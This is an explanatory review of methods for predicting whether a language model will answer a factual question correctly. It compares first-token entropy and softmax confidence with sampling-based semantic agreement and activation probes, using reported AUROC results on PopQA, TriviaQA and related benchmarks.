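# Predicting whether a language model will answer correctly from its first-token entropy and softmax confidence

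## What a model computes before its first word, and how a prediction of correctness is scored

A large language model answers a question one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a mark such as a line break. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Wrong answers tend to be as fluent as right ones, so a reader can seldom tell from the wording alone which answers are wrong. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) count any factually incorrect answer as a hallucination, as do most studies of question answering, though the word has wider meanings elsewhere.

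Some research tries to predict a language model's errors from its token probabilities and internal vectors, especially those available at the start of the answer. A system with a good predictor could withhold a doubtful answer, or check it against a source, before the user saw any of it. Some researchers hold that it is enough to measure how widely the model spreads probability over the possible first tokens of the answer. Others hold that the internal vectors are a better signal, or that no single token position provides enough information. Most of the evidence comes from closed-book question answering, where the model must answer from what it learned in training, without consulting documents.

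### From the prompt to the next-token distribution

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what follows as a running sum. Each token position has one vector, and every layer of the network adds to it twice. First an attention block brings in information from the current position and the positions before it. Then a feedforward block transforms the vector where it stands. For layer l:

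x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + feedforward(l)

The vectors this process produces at each layer are the model's activations. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 numbers for a single token position. The same paper notes that the last position of the prompt matters most because attention draws only on earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model makes its first prediction from that position.

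To make that prediction, the model multiplies the last layer's vector by a large matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With L(y) for the logit of token y, and a sum that runs over every token z in the vocabulary:

P(y) = exp(L(y)) / Σ exp(L(z))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. A token whose logit is 2.89 higher than another's gets 18 times its probability. Adding five to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits and not on their overall level. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, also tested the highest raw logit, which retains that information, as a predictor of correctness. It did worse than the highest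 probability for ten of the twelve models where they could compare the two.

The softmax outputs the next-token distribution at the end of one pass through the network, before the model has generated any text. A decoding rule then picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model appends the token to its input and runs again for the next.

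The distribution is a fixed function of the last layer's vector, so the activations must hold at least as much information as the probabilities. Whether any extra information is related to correctness is an empirical question. Researchers usually test this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer will be right.

### Entropy and maximum softmax probability

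A distribution over a hundred thousand tokens is unwieldy, and most methods reduce it to one number. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the single most likely token:

MSP = max P(y)

Entropy takes in the rest of the distribution as well. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, define it for one token position as

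H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its highest value, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a vocabulary had only four tokens. Dividing the entropy by log 4, about 1.39, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Probabilities | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy (nats) | Entropy / log 4 |
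|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.92 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the most likely token contributes only 0.09 of the 0.43 nats of entropy, and the rest comes from three tokens that share a tenth of the probability. Entropy depends on how probability is spread among the less likely tokens, which the maximum does not capture. The last two rows have the same maximum but very different entropies, because a tie between two tokens leaves less uncertainty than one favourite with the remaining probability scattered across others.

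Real vocabularies call for a shortcut. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, keep the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and define first-token confidence as

phi_first = 1 − H / log K, with K = 100

A phi_first of 1 means that one token has all the probability, and 0 means that the probability is spread evenly over all 100 tokens. The value depends on K. If the first row of the table were a complete distribution, phi_first would be 0.91 when dividing by log 100 and 0.69 when dividing by log 4. A phi_first of 0.9 therefore means little on its own, although for a fixed K the division never changes which of two entropies is larger. People without direct access to a model often have fewer than 100 tokens to work with. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the top 20 log-probabilities through their APIs,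 which makes the computed entropy a slight underestimate.

Researchers had linked entropy to error before today's chat models. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, studied four image-captioning systems and labelled by hand whether each verb fitted the picture. Depending on the system, 0 to 3% of verbs were wrong when the entropy at the verb was below 0.8, and 22 to 44% were wrong when it was above 4.0. They also noted that entropy rises as much when a model divides probability among several acceptable continuations as when it divides it between true and false ones, although only the latter is directly connected to error.

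Tokens are often pieces of words. If two candidate names begin with the same token, first-token entropy can be low even when both names are still likely. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) compared first-token entropy with an estimate of entropy over whole words, as predictors of human behaviour in language experiments. The two measures often led to different results, and in many cases the whole-word estimate fitted the human data better.

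### Which moment counts as "before the first word"

Papers on this subject use phrases such as "first token" and "before generation" for at least three different readings.

The earliest position is the last prompt token. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it the answer-onset position in *HalluTracer* and read activations there. In a chat model, this token is usually a formatting marker that opens the assistant's turn rather than a word of the question, but its activations can use information from every token before it.

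The next reading is the distribution over the first generated token. The model computes it at the last prompt token, in the same pass as the previous reading, and the two differ in what the researcher extracts. Snyder and colleagues use the term "first generation position" for the point after the model has processed the input and before it emits anything. In their experiments, 96% of the responses began with a line break, so a confident distribution at that position may reflect only how predictable the layout is.

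Gabriel and Wang take the distribution at a later point, the first content token. The model decodes greedily, and they skip any leading spaces, punctuation and set phrases such as "Answer:" to find this token. Their prompt tells the model to answer in as few words as possible, without explanation, so the token comes early. For multiple-choice questions, Plaut and colleagues similarly search the response for the letter of the chosen option and record its probability.

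| Reading | What the researcher takes | Text already emitted |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Activations, at one layer or many | None |
| First generated token | Next-token distribution | None |
| First content token | Next-token distribution | None, or a few tokens of formatting |

Strictly speaking, only the first two readings come before any text. The third may need several decoding steps, and its distribution depends on the tokens those steps produced. For a short factual answer, the delay is trivial. The difference matters more for interpreting results, because a paper that reports success "at the first token" may have measured the model's prediction of a line break or of a name.

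### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

To test any of these signals, researchers give a model a set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and measure how well the score separates the two groups. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports values between about 0.6 and 0.85 for first-token entropy across 16 models.

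AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives a proof that any strictly increasing rescaling preserves the order of every pair, and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. Entropy can therefore be compared by AUROC with scores that are probabilities of being right, even though it is not one itself.

Calibration is separate from ranking. A score is calibrated if its value matches the frequency of success, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error, the common summary, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of right answers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose maximum softmax probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is badly miscalibrated because all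 its answers at 0.8 are wrong, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes the reverse case, in which a model reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% right. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

Real chat models look more like the first case. Plaut and colleagues tested 14 of them on five multiple-choice datasets and found most of them overconfident. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated, as the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the more accurate models were much better at ranking their correct answers above their wrong ones. Accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.83, and average AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, barely above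 guessing, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the pattern is safer to rely on than the exact values.

Every AUROC also depends on how the answers were marked, and marking errors can favour one model. Snyder and colleagues accept an answer if it contains the reference answer, a rule that agreed with a majority of three human judges in 98 of 100 cases. The automatic scorer in earlier versions of Cacioli's study missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mostly because the models had put the right name inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli corrected the labels, the AUROC for Mistral-7B on the TriviaQA question set fell from 0.855 to 0.792 with no change to the model or its confidence scores, a drop that is often larger than the differences between methods in this field.

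### Methods that sample several answers

The main alternatives to a single reading use several answers to the same question. Self-consistency samples answers at random and measures how far they agree. Plain string matching would treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as a disagreement, so later methods group answers by meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure for semantic entropy: answers are sampled, two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other, and entropy is computed over clusters instead of tokens. Semantic agreement is a simpler statistic from the same clusters, the share of sampled answers that mean the same as the model's main answer. If the main answer to a question about Australia's capital is Canberra, and ten samples give Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, semantic agreement is 0.7 and semantic entropy, with each cluster's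 share as its probability, is about 0.80 nats. Unlike token entropy, both measures ignore differences in wording. In Gabriel and Wang's setup, however, they require eleven generations instead of one, plus a second model to judge which answers mean the same. With ten samples, agreement can also take only eleven possible values, so many answers tie.

### What an AUROC of 0.82 buys

An AUROC is hard to translate into practice because it is based on comparing random pairs of answers. In practice, a user sets a confidence threshold, and the system answers above it and abstains below it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the two standard measures for this: coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

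Gabriel and Wang's averages make a convenient test case: an AUROC of 0.82 for phi_first, and 42% of answers right. Suppose that the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong answers each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have equal width. Guo and colleagues give the formula that connects AUROC to the distance between such curves:

AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gap is measured in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.82 corresponds to a gap of about 1.29, so the curves overlap a good deal.

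Now put the threshold one standard deviation above the average wrong answer. About 62% of right answers clear it, and about 16% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions the model would have got 420 right and 580 wrong. The system gives 259 of the right answers and 92 of the wrong ones, 351 in all. That is 35% of the questions, with about 74% of the answers right. The cost is 161 right answers that the user never sees. Moving the threshold trades coverage against accuracy:

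| Threshold (standard deviations above the average wrong answer) | Questions answered | Right among those |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 42% |
| 0 | 67% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 65% |
| 1.0 | 35% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 82% |
| 2.0 | 11% | 88% |

At 35% coverage, about 61% of the accepted answers would be correct with an AUROC of 0.70, and about 84% with an AUROC of 0.90. So a gain of a few hundredths in AUROC, the usual margin between competing methods, adds a few percentage points of accuracy at a fixed coverage.

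These figures are illustrations calculated from the stated assumptions, not measurements. The raw scores need not follow bell curves, as long as some increasing rescaling would make them do so, because thresholds, like AUROC, depend only on the order of the scores. Cacioli's data support this assumption for a related score, the average log-probability of the whole answer, where the bell-curve model fitted closely for all four language models in the study. The assumption of equal widths is more doubtful. On TriviaQA, the ratio of the wrong-answer curve's width to the right-answer curve's width ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. Using those extremes in the same calculation changes the 74% to about 76% and 73%, a small correction at this threshold.

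The share of right answers matters far more. The 42% averages two question sets. The three models got 24% right on PopQA, which asks about many obscure entities, and 59% on TriviaQA. With an AUROC of 0.82 and a threshold of 1.0 in both cases, about 55% of the answers given would be right if the model's overall accuracy were 24%, and about 85% if it were 59%.

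## The view that the first answer token is enough

Gabriel and Wang argue that a single token is enough because the first content token of a short factual answer commits the model to an entity. When a model names the capital of Australia, for example, that token might be "Can" or "Sydney", and the rest of the name follows almost automatically. If they are right, sampling several answers and counting how many agree is a slow way to estimate probabilities that the model has already computed.

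Suppose "Can" has a probability of 70%, "Sydney" 20% and "Mel" 10%, and each token fully determines the city. Ten sampled answers will contain Canberra seven times on average, but the count will be between five and nine in about 92% of cases. A single forward pass gives the 70% exactly, so semantic agreement would be a noisy estimate of a number already computed when generating the first answer.

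### Does the first token commit the model?

*On the Tip of the Tongue* tests this premise by changing the first token. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly, started the response with the first token of the correct answer, and let the model continue greedily. They excluded one-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer. Across 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. A random token in the same place lowered accuracy by about 23 points on average. A plausible but wrong token, tried on two Llama models, lowered it by 7 to 15 points, and a neutral opening phrase made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer hints combined.

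The hint carries information, so a model told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. This matters little for Gabriel and Wang's argument, because the rest of the answer depends on how it starts, whether or not the model is guessing.

A wrong answer can begin with the same token as the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that writes Adam Levine when it should answer Adam Smith. They counted wrong answers whose first token also begins an accepted form of the right answer, where those forms together had at least 20% of the probability. These made up 24% of the errors of Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those of Llama-3.1-70B. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the first token matched that of the reference answer in only about 7% of errors, averaged over its models.

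Part of the gap arises because Yeom and colleagues count any alias of the answer, while *On the Tip of the Tongue* counts only its main form. Marking probably contributes too. Yeom and colleagues use string matching, which marked 33% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers right on a mix of TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The judge model in *On the Tip of the Tongue* accepted 77% of the same model's answers on TriviaQA and 40% on NQ-Open. Some answers that began correctly but were marked wrong may therefore have been right answers in an unexpected form. In the real errors, the decisive choice comes at the second token or later, after the point that phi_first measures.

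First-token entropy also has the problem that Xiao and Wang noted: it rises even when a model is uncertain only about wording. Yeom and colleagues show a case where the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24% to "Saint", 13% to "C" and 12% to "St", so about half of the probability was on the right building. But greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it was the most likely single token at 31%. The split among the three openings of the right answer also raises the entropy, just as a split among three rival answers would.

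This problem seems to shrink as models get larger. Yeom and colleagues looked at errors where the right answer had substantial probability but the model output a wrong token, and calculated how many spellings effectively shared the right answer's probability. The average fell from 1.9 in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to 1.1 in one with 72 billion.

### From a greedy answer to phi_first

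To calculate phi_first, a script finds the first content token in a greedy answer of up to 32 tokens, or uses the first generated token if there is no content token. It then applies the formula given earlier to the 100 most probable tokens at that position. For the three-way split between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the entropy is 0.80 nats and phi_first is 0.83. The method needs no second model, and it needs no labelled examples, unlike the classifiers that Snyder and colleagues trained on softmax outputs.

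The method relies on the prompt asking for a very short answer. If the model began with "The capital of Australia is", the script would treat "The" as the first content token, and phi_first would measure how predictable the opening of the sentence was. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) had already used a similar approach in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, asking the model to answer in one word so that the confidence score reflects as much of the answer's meaning as possible. They note that this approach has limits for long-form answers, and Gabriel and Wang also restrict their claim to short factual answers.

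### Results on PopQA and TriviaQA

Gabriel and Wang tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered the same 2,000 questions, 1,000 from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a list of accepted answers.

Gabriel and Wang mainly compared the first-token measure with semantic agreement over ten sampled answers. They also tried versions that take less compute and compare strings instead of meanings, using the whole answer, its first three words or its first word. For stated confidence, they showed the model its own answer and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that it was correct.

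| Question set | Model | Answers right | phi_first | Semantic agreement | Stated confidence | p-value, phi_first against semantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 | 0.082 |
| PopQA | Mistral | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 | below 0.001 |
| PopQA | Qwen | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 | 0.105 |
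| TriviaQA | Mistral | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| Mean | | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 | |

The three score columns are AUROCs. phi_first averaged 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA, against 0.839 and 0.748 for semantic agreement. Comparing whole strings did about as well as comparing meanings, with a mean of 0.791, which makes sense when most answers are a few words long. Agreement on the first word alone was weaker, at 0.752. Gabriel and Wang suggest that phi_first has a smaller advantage on TriviaQA because the answers there are longer and more varied in wording, so sampling provides more information.

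The p-values come from a paired bootstrap. Gabriel and Wang resampled the 1,000 questions with replacement 1,000 times and counted how often phi_first failed to beat semantic agreement. Its lead is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in three of the six combinations of model and question set. Dividing the threshold by six, a common correction for six tests, would leave two, both on PopQA. The combinations are also not independent, because the three models answered the same questions. Gabriel and Wang therefore say that phi_first matches semantic agreement, not that it is generally better.

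Gabriel and Wang's sampling settings may also have made semantic agreement a weaker predictor. They sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier, and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens holding 95% of the probability. Suppose one first token has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has 10%. Temperature 0.7 raises the more likely token to about 96%, and top-p then removes the alternative. All ten samples will start the same way, just as they would if the more likely token had started at 99.9%, but phi_first is 0.93 in the first case and 0.998 in the second. These settings remove the less likely token in any two-way split more uneven than about 89 to 11. Gabriel and Wang describe their AUROCs as untuned, and a higher temperature might have narrowed or closed the gap between semantic agreement and phi_first.

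### Whether sampling adds anything

If the first token already contains the information that sampling measures, adding semantic agreement to phi_first should barely improve the prediction. Gabriel and Wang checked this with what they call a subsumption test. They correlated the two scores across questions, then fitted a logistic regression that predicts correctness from both and compared its AUROC with that of phi_first alone.

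| Question set | Model | Correlation | AUROC gained by adding semantic agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama | 0.76 | 0.017 |
| PopQA | Mistral | 0.59 | 0.009 |
| PopQA | Qwen | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.74 | 0.019 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.54 | 0.045 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.67 | 0.024 |
| Mean | | 0.67 | 0.021 |

Gabriel and Wang conclude that phi_first captures most of the information in semantic agreement, but their results support a weaker claim. The two scores have a correlation of 0.67, so they share about 45% of their variance. Adding the samples raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, but phi_first's average lead over semantic agreement was only 0.027, so if the lead counts as an advantage, the gain does too. For Mistral on TriviaQA, adding the samples raised the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.772, a gain larger than phi_first's lead over semantic agreement in five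 of the six combinations.

Other researchers treat token-probability scores and scores based on sampled answers as complementary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) argues that the two miss different errors. Comparing samples does little to reveal an error when the model repeats the same wrong meaning, but token probabilities may still help there. The paper combines the scores, for instance by choosing between them based on how many clusters of meaning the samples form.

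In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) measured how often sampling-based scores and token-probability scores disagree on wrong answers. For each model and question set, Chauhan took the best score of each kind and set a threshold for it. On TriviaQA, 21 to 31% of wrong answers fell below one threshold but not the other, and on PopQA 26 to 35% did. These shares overstate how much the scores complement each other, because two noisy measures of the same thing will also disagree near their thresholds. The AUROC of a combined score is a better test, and in Gabriel and Wang's own figures sampling makes a modest contribution.

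### Answer length and cost

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a score that only tracked length would still appear to predict errors. Across the six combinations, the correlation between phi_first and the number of answer tokens was between −0.11 and −0.25, so the two share at most about 6% of their variance. Gabriel and Wang then removed the part of each variable that correctness explains. On PopQA the remaining correlation was close to zero, between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA it was still −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, so phi_first is slightly lower for longer answers there even after accounting for correctness. The effect is too small to explain the AUROCs.

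The strongest argument for phi_first is that it saves computation. It uses the one greedy answer that the system would generate anyway and adds only a sum over 100 numbers. Semantic agreement requires ten more answers and a second model, which compares each new answer with one representative of every existing cluster. If the samples form four clusters, this can take about forty comparisons for one question. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the computation. However, sampling works with any model that produces text, while phi_first needs access to token probabilities.

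### The first token against the whole answer

Greedy decoding also gives the probability of every later token. Averaging the log-probabilities over the whole answer gives the sequence likelihood, an older score that takes equally little compute. Gabriel and Wang did not test it. Yeom and colleagues compared it with the first token's log-probability on 3,000 short factual questions, using Qwen3.5-9B. The first token's log-probability had an AUROC of 0.812, and the sequence likelihood had an AUROC of 0.806.

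*On the Tip of the Tongue* reports a similar result for the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. Entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. The first token's entropy separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average over all answer tokens, while the second and third tokens did much worse.

For short answers, the later tokens therefore add almost nothing to the prediction. This also means phi_first is not clearly more accurate than sequence likelihood, but it is available before the model finishes the answer.

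Gabriel and Wang also left out P(True), which asks the model whether its proposed answer is true and takes the probability of "True" as the score. This requires a second, short pass. P(True) was the best of five scores based on token probabilities in seven of Chauhan's twelve combinations of model and question set. The five did not include phi_first, so how it compares with P(True) is unknown.

### Other sizes and newer models

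*On the Tip of the Tongue* comes closest to an independent replication. It covers 16 models on 13,635 questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions, another set of real search queries. The researchers measured entropy at the first generated token, and showed the model five worked examples so that it would begin directly with the answer. They did not compare it with sampling. The AUROCs were:

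| Family | AUROC of first-token entropy, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M: 0.633; 1B: 0.668; 4B: 0.757; 12B: 0.778; 27B: 0.763 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B: 0.773; 3B: 0.819; 8B: 0.809; 70B: 0.832 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B: 0.729; 1.5B: 0.801; 3B: 0.758; 7B: 0.738; 14B: 0.704; 32B: 0.761; 72B: 0.752 |

The signal exists in every model, including those with 70 billion parameters. Size has no consistent effect beyond the smallest Gemma models. Yeom and colleagues, using token probability and stricter marking, found lower values for the largest models, 0.719 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.705 for Qwen2.5-72B. Their Llama result fell slightly from 8 to 70 billion parameters, whereas the one in *On the Tip of the Tongue* rose.

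Chauhan's study includes two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, tested on 500 questions per set with five samples at temperature 1. The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each kind.

| Question set | Model | Best sampling score | Best token-probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.810 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.655 | 0.670 |
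| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.695 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| PopQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.787 | 0.686 |

In five of the six rows, the two kinds of score are within 0.03 of each other, as expected from Gabriel and Wang's results. The exception is Gemini on PopQA, where sampling was better by 0.10. Both kinds did much worse on TriviaQA with the two commercial models than with Llama. Chauhan attributes this to a larger share of confident, repeated errors, which neither kind can detect. All these figures somewhat overstate how well the scores perform, because Chauhan picked the best of six sampling methods and the best of five token-based ones on the same questions used to report them. By late 2026, both commercial models were also well behind the strongest ones available.

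*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that token entropy fails completely in small models on multiple-choice questions. In its example, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrongly answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The paper takes this as evidence that sampling reveals uncertainty that token probabilities miss.

But the two readings cannot come from the same distribution. The paper puts the probability of each token in such answers above 0.999, and at 0.999 the chance that three samples out of five differ from the most likely token is about one in a hundred million. Lowering the top option among four from 99.9% to 40% would require a sampling temperature above 11 (a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged). So either the samples must have come from different settings or a different prompt, or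 the entropy must have been computed from probabilities that an earlier step had already sharpened. The example shows the need to check how software reports probabilities more than it counts against first-token entropy.

### The judge and the choice of K

Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that their judge, a Qwen model, might favour the answers of the Qwen model under test, and they did no human grading. *On the Tip of the Tongue* used a judge from outside all three model families, gpt-oss-120b, and one of its authors checked 200 verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-8B in four languages. The author agreed with the judge on 93% of them, and 13 of the 14 disagreements were over correct answers that the judge had marked wrong.

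With this judge, first-token entropy did worse for Qwen2.5-7B (0.738) than for Llama-3.1-8B (0.809). In Gabriel and Wang's data, the Qwen model was slightly ahead on PopQA and only 0.022 behind on TriviaQA. A biased judge would produce this discrepancy, but the prompts and most of the questions also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the judge was biased.

They also kept K at 100 throughout. A different K could change the ranking of answers only through the tokens it leaves out, which matter most when the distribution is flat and phi_first is already low. *On the Tip of the Tongue* kept the top 1,000 tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting entropy estimate had a 0.999 correlation with the exact entropy. K is therefore unlikely to matter much at 100 or above. The effect could be larger with only 20 tokens,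 the most that some commercial APIs have offered.

### What the question alone might predict

The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline that uses only the question. Seo and colleagues argue that an error predictor can score well by recognising types of question that models usually get wrong, without any information about whether the model being tested can answer the specific question.

PopQA is prone to such shortcuts because its questions come from a few templates. *PretrainRL* (2026) lists fifteen in its version of the dataset. Of the 12,518 questions in that version, 1,784 have the form "Who was the director of…?", 1,671 ask about screenwriters, 824 ask what country something is in, and 622 ask about capitals. A question about a country has a couple of hundred possible answers, while one about a screenwriter has many thousands. First-token entropy and the chance of a correct answer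 could therefore both depend on the template.

Suppose half the questions in a dataset use a template that the model answers correctly 50% of the time, and the other half use one that it answers correctly 5% of the time. Overall accuracy is then 27.5%, close to the real figures on PopQA. A score based only on the template, and so identical for every question that shares one, would have an AUROC of 0.78. phi_first averaged 0.875 on PopQA, so in such a dataset the template could account for most of its margin over guessing.

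Models recall facts about famous people and works more reliably, but popularity also affects their wrong answers. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in roughly 40 to 70% of errors, the model named an entity more popular than the correct one. The paper suggests that popularity by itself raises an entity's probability. First-token entropy may therefore reflect how famous the candidates are as well as whether the model knows the fact.

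Phi_first remains just as useful on questions like those in PopQA, even if it relies on a shortcut, but the result may not carry over to questions of a single type or to a different mix. Anyone could check this directly by calculating the AUROC of phi_first separately within each template, and again among entities of similar popularity, because Gabriel and Wang have published their code and their outputs for every question.

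## The view that activations carry more than output probabilities

First-token entropy reduces the model's computation on a question to one number. Other researchers train probes on the model's activations, which capture much more of that computation, and argue that activations differ between right and wrong answers even where the output probabilities are similar. A probe needs hundreds or thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so it is worth training only if it predicts correctness clearly better than phi_first.

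### Four signals at the first generated token

Snyder and colleagues first posted their comparison in December 2023 and presented it at the KDD conference in 2024. They recorded four signals at the first generation position, before the model produces any text.

The first signal is the full next-token distribution, which the researchers expected to be flatter before a wrong answer. When asked which Scottish hero became guardian of Scotland in 1297, Falcon-40B named Robert the Bruce instead of William Wallace. Its ten most likely first tokens were much closer in probability than when it correctly answered that the resort of Sliema is on the island of Malta.

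Input attributions measure how much each token of the question contributed to the first output token. Snyder and colleagues computed them with integrated gradients, which moves from an input of zeros to the real input in 50 steps and adds up how strongly the output token's probability responds to each part of the input along the way. They expected right answers to depend on a few key words, such as "town" and "island" in the Sliema question, and wrong answers to depend a little on every word.

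The other two signals come from the network's last layer. One is from its attention block, and the other, which the researchers call the fully-connected activations, is from its feedforward block. They describe the attention signal as "self-attention scores", but their classifier for it took a fixed-size input, while the number of attention weights grows with the length of the question. The signal is therefore probably the attention block's output vector rather than the weights.

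A separate neural network for each signal was trained to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The number of attributions varies with the question, so the attribution classifier was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. The other three classifiers each had a single hidden layer of 256 units. All four were trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the remaining 20%.

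The six language models were OpenLLaMA at 7 and 13 billion parameters, OPT at 6.7 and 30 billion, and Falcon at 7 and 40 billion. Of the questions, 10,000 came from TriviaQA. The rest came from T-REx, a collection of facts, each stored as two entities and the relation between them. Snyder and colleagues turned these facts into questions about capitals (10,000), founders of organisations (7,379) and birthplaces (10,000).

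The table gives the average test AUROC, calculated from the six models' results, and its last row gives the range of individual results.

| Question set | Answers right | Attributions | Softmax probabilities | Self-attention | Fully-connected activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 26–67% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Capitals | 33–46% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Founders | 22–33% | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
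| Places of birth | 6–13% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| All four together | | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Range | | 0.34–0.68 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.64–0.82 |

The fully-connected activations did better than the softmax probabilities in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and single question set, by 0.07 on average. The exception was Falcon-7B on founders, where the activations scored 0.70 and the softmax probabilities 0.72. A lead in 23 of 24 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance, although some of the margins are only 0.01, which is within the noise of a test on 2,000 questions.

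The highest figures for a single question set are the least certain. Falcon-40B got 6% of the birthplace questions right, so the test set contains about 120 right answers and the margin of error is about 0.05 either way. The same questions show why Snyder and colleagues preferred AUROC to plain accuracy. Their classifier judged 94% of Falcon-40B's birthplace answers correctly, but a rule that calls every answer wrong would also be correct 94% of the time.

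Attributions performed no better than guessing on average, probably because nearly every response began with a line break, so the attributions measured which words of the question led the model to emit one. A classifier that has learned nothing should score about 0.5, give or take 0.03 on a test of this size, but on capitals the attribution classifier scored between 0.34 and 0.43 for five of the six models. That suggests a fault in the training or scoring, so these results are weak evidence about attributions in general.

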